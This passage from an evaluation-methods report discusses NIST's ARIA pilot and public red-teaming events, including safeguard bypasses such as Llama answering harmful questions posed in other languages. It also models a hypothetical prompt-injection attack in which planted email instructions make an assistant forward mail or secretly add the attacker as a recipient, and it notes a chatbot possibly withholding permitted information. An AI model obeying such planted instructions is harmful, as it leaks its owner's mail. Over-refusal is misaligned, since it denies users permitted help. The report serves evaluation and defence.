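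The TV Spoilers column is the closest the pilot comes to a privacy result. Field testers strongly disagreed that they had received spoilers, while annotators scored the same kind of session 3.26 for guardrail violations. The application may have avoided spoilers by saying too little, since annotators also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, and testers rated it only middling for helpfulness and completeness. In that case, the two groups noticed the same fault and described it differently. Testers may instead have missed leaks that annotators caught, as a viewer who hasn't seen a series might not recognise a spoiler. Separate items for leaks and for excessive refusals would show which explanation is right.

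Across all questions, annotators gave higher risk scores than testers in five of the six available comparisons. The exception was field testing of the television application. Part of the gap comes from an item on superfluous content. Its field-testing scores were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for three applications with different models and tasks, and its red-teaming score was 4.69 for all three. Such similar scores probably reflect how NIST handled sparse data more than the applications themselves. Only two annotators worked on that category, and they made 65 annotations in the entire pilot. Without this item, the annotators' field-testing score for the meal planner falls from 3.56 to 2.92, closer to the testers' 2.03.

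### What "field testing" left out

NIST assigned field testers goals to pursue with unfamiliar chatbots, although the testers chose the television series, meal or trip themselves. Testers reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, which is weaker evidence than whether they cooked it. Schwartz and colleagues describe the setting as "quasi-real world conditions", which seems fair. They planned from the start for the pilot to be much smaller than the first full evaluation.

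For the email assistant, the pilot's omissions matter more than its number of testers. The applications had to be text chatbots, and no scenario gave them a mailbox or hid a stranger's instructions in what they read. Field testers faced no planted attacks, so the pilot has no detection rate. The red teamers' questionnaire included a question about harmful results outside the assigned scenario, which prize competitions usually leave out. In Gaikwad's terms, this is a small attempt to extend the list of harms as well as search it, but the answers don't count towards the CoRIx score.

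NIST has continued to develop the method. Its publications page lists an ARIA planning manual, dated 18 September 2026, on the parts of such an evaluation. A month earlier, NIST had asked for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments. The documents listed among NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* resources in June 2026 all concerned the pilot, and there is no sign of results from a second round. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that NIST also started a separate programme that tests models on hidden datasets, which should keep developers from training on the answers. The programme's first tests cover image analysis.

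### Public red-teaming events

The non-profit organisation Humane Intelligence ran the pilot's public red teaming in September and October 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes it along with two related events. Any adult living in the United States could enter the online qualifier, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as security specialists.

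They then recruited from the 30 highest scorers for an event that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, in Virginia. Four model owners submitted products, including a text-to-video generator and a system that answers questions about documents. Two teams attacked the products using six risk categories from NIST's guidance on generative AI. The teams also had to assess how useful those categories were, so the event tested the threat model as well as the products.

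Kennedy and colleagues give few findings in writing and call their government partner "undisclosed". The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, gives more detail. It reports that about 40 researchers took part and that they tested Meta's Llama model, the modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards, some of which made systems disclose personal data. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in languages such as Russian or Gujarati. Participants also found some of NIST's categories too vague to use.

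The 139 is a count of methods, with no published number of attempts, so the success rate of the attacks can't be calculated from it. The findings would still have been useful to other developers in 2024. But according to people who spoke to WIRED, officials withheld the finished report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so this explanation comes only from unnamed sources. The report was still unpublished when The Decoder wrote about it in 2025.

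Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held the third event with Humane Intelligence in late 2024, covering bias in nine countries and their languages. Kennedy and colleagues say data from the event helped build new benchmarks. This is a practical way to combine the two methods, since failures that people find can become regression tests for later models.

Public events can also serve their organisers more than the public. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and observation at three events, asks whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Volunteers who find 139 flaws but never see the report have reason to suspect that they are being used as a resource.

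### The same answer for different users

ARIA's annotators judged whether an answer broke the scenario's rules, but an answer can follow every rule and still be dangerous for a particular person. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this changes safety ratings for advice on health and personal finance.

Researchers wrote 48 questions, modelled on Reddit posts, that revealed nothing about the person asking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be poor, isolated and chronically ill. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with a client's profile.

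| Client's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | About 5 | About 4 for health, about 5 for finance |
| High | About 5 | About 3 |

The answers were identical in both conditions, and only the judge's knowledge of the clients changed. Without client profiles, the test would have rated advice as safe that the same judge considered somewhat unsafe for the most vulnerable clients after seeing their profiles.

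Real users might avoid the problem by mentioning their circumstances. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable clients, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. Ratings did not differ significantly between facts that users said they would mention and facts that professionals thought most relevant. The users' and professionals' lists shared on average 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

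No human expert checked o3's ratings. The judge might mark an answer down because the profile mentions illness and debt, even when the advice is sound. Kempermann and colleagues take the consistent pattern across models and subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable, but the same judge rated every answer, so such a bias would produce the same consistency. The direction of the effect is plausible, but doctors and financial advisers still need to confirm the two-point drop.

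The study concerns advice rather than attacks, but the same problem affects estimates of loss per case. If the email assistant forwards a message containing its owner's home address, most owners lose nothing, but one hiding from a violent former partner could be in danger. Testers can score this difference only if the test case describes the owner.

### A sequence for the email assistant

No published evaluation yet covers the whole path from exposure to loss for an agent like the email assistant. The methods needed for one exist, however, and the order in which testers use them matters. In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas also plan field testing and red teaming around the setting where people will use a system. The following example of a combined evaluation uses invented numbers.

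The developer first gathers field evidence by scanning incoming mail to see which attacks arrive, and by surveying and interviewing owners to learn what they let the assistant do. The developer should also ask people outside the company which dangers this evidence misses. Suppose the developer estimates from these records that there will be 100 attacks per million tasks. Eighty are plain instructions to forward mail, which leave a visible trace in the assistant's summary. The other 20 quietly add the attacker as a second recipient.

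Automated tests then search for plain and hidden attacks that work, using an attacker that adapts to the assistant's defences. People check a sample of the results for judging errors. In this example, the assistant follows 2% of the plain attacks and 20% of the hidden ones.

Users then take part in an experiment in which most tasks are clean and a few contain harmless copies of the attacks that worked. Researchers record how often participants stop an email triggered by an attack before it is sent, and how often they stop a legitimate one. Suppose participants stop 50% of the plain attacks and 5% of the hidden ones.

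| Kind of attack | Attacks per million tasks | Compromises | Stopped by owners | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 80 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hidden second recipient | 20 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Total | 100 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

The automated tests should come first because they determine which attacks the participants should see. If researchers ran the experiment first and planted attacks in the proportions in which they arrive, participants would stop 41% of them. Applying that rate to the 5.6 compromises predicts that 3.3 would go unstopped. This prediction is more than a quarter too low because the assistant already resists most of the attacks that people would notice.

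The developer writes the prediction down before release and then checks it. Complaints would not reveal the hidden attacks, so the developer has to look for emails sent to addresses the owner never asked for. Inspecting everyone's mail would create a new privacy risk, but the developer could monitor decoy mailboxes and the accounts of owners who agree to it.

A million monitored tasks provide only a weak check on the prediction. If the true average is 5.6 compromises, chance alone would often produce anything from 2 to 11. With ten million tasks the expected number is 56, and a count outside the range of about 41 to 71 would show that something in the prediction was wrong. The separate factors help to locate the error. If monitoring found 168 compromises and three times as many attacks as predicted, the estimate of exposure was wrong and the laboratory tests were about right. If it found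 168 compromises but the number of attacks matched the prediction, the developer should suspect that attackers had found methods the automated search missed.

### Cost, delay and products that change

These combined evaluations cost more than running a benchmark. Greenberg and colleagues mention that studies of people and red teaming can require substantial upfront investment, including specialised staff. Participants' pay is a small part of the cost. Comparing two warnings costs about €1,300 in pay, using the rates and group sizes from the earlier HAT-Lab calculation. Even with ten times as many people, an experiment with mostly clean tasks would cost about €13,000. Building a convincing simulated mailbox and employing people to run the study probably costs far more.

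Whether an elaborate study is worthwhile depends on the number of users. In the original example, the expected loss was $900 per million tasks, too little to justify one. At a billion tasks a year, the expected loss would be $900,000, while the cost of the study would stay the same. Small developers could share that cost. NIST designed its scenarios for reuse and gave participants a common interface to adapt to their own applications. HAT-Lab could serve as a reusable platform for experiments with compromised agents.

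Delay is a more serious objection. ARIA's public red teaming ended in October 2024, and the pilot report appeared 13 months later, in November 2025. Anthropic published system cards for three successive versions of its Fable model between June and November 2026. A developer releasing models at that pace would receive the results after it had replaced the version tested.

But some factors can remain accurate after an update. A new model changes the compromise rate, which software can remeasure within hours or days. The rate at which people stop attacks depends mainly on what they see on the screen, so the old figure may still hold if the screen and the kinds of successful attack stay the same. It becomes doubtful when the developer adds a permission, redesigns the approval prompt or blocks the attacks that people used to notice. A new model could also write summaries that make people more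 or less suspicious, so the developer can't rely on the old figure indefinitely.

Researchers can repeat small studies to check whether an earlier finding still holds. If 30 people each face one attack and half of them stop it, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, which is too wide for a precise estimate, but a fall from 50% to 10% would be obvious. Pooling six monthly rounds would reduce the margin to about 7 points, provided nothing important had changed between them. Reliably detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would still take more people, about 390 in each group. Each round also needs participants who haven't been debriefed in an earlier one.
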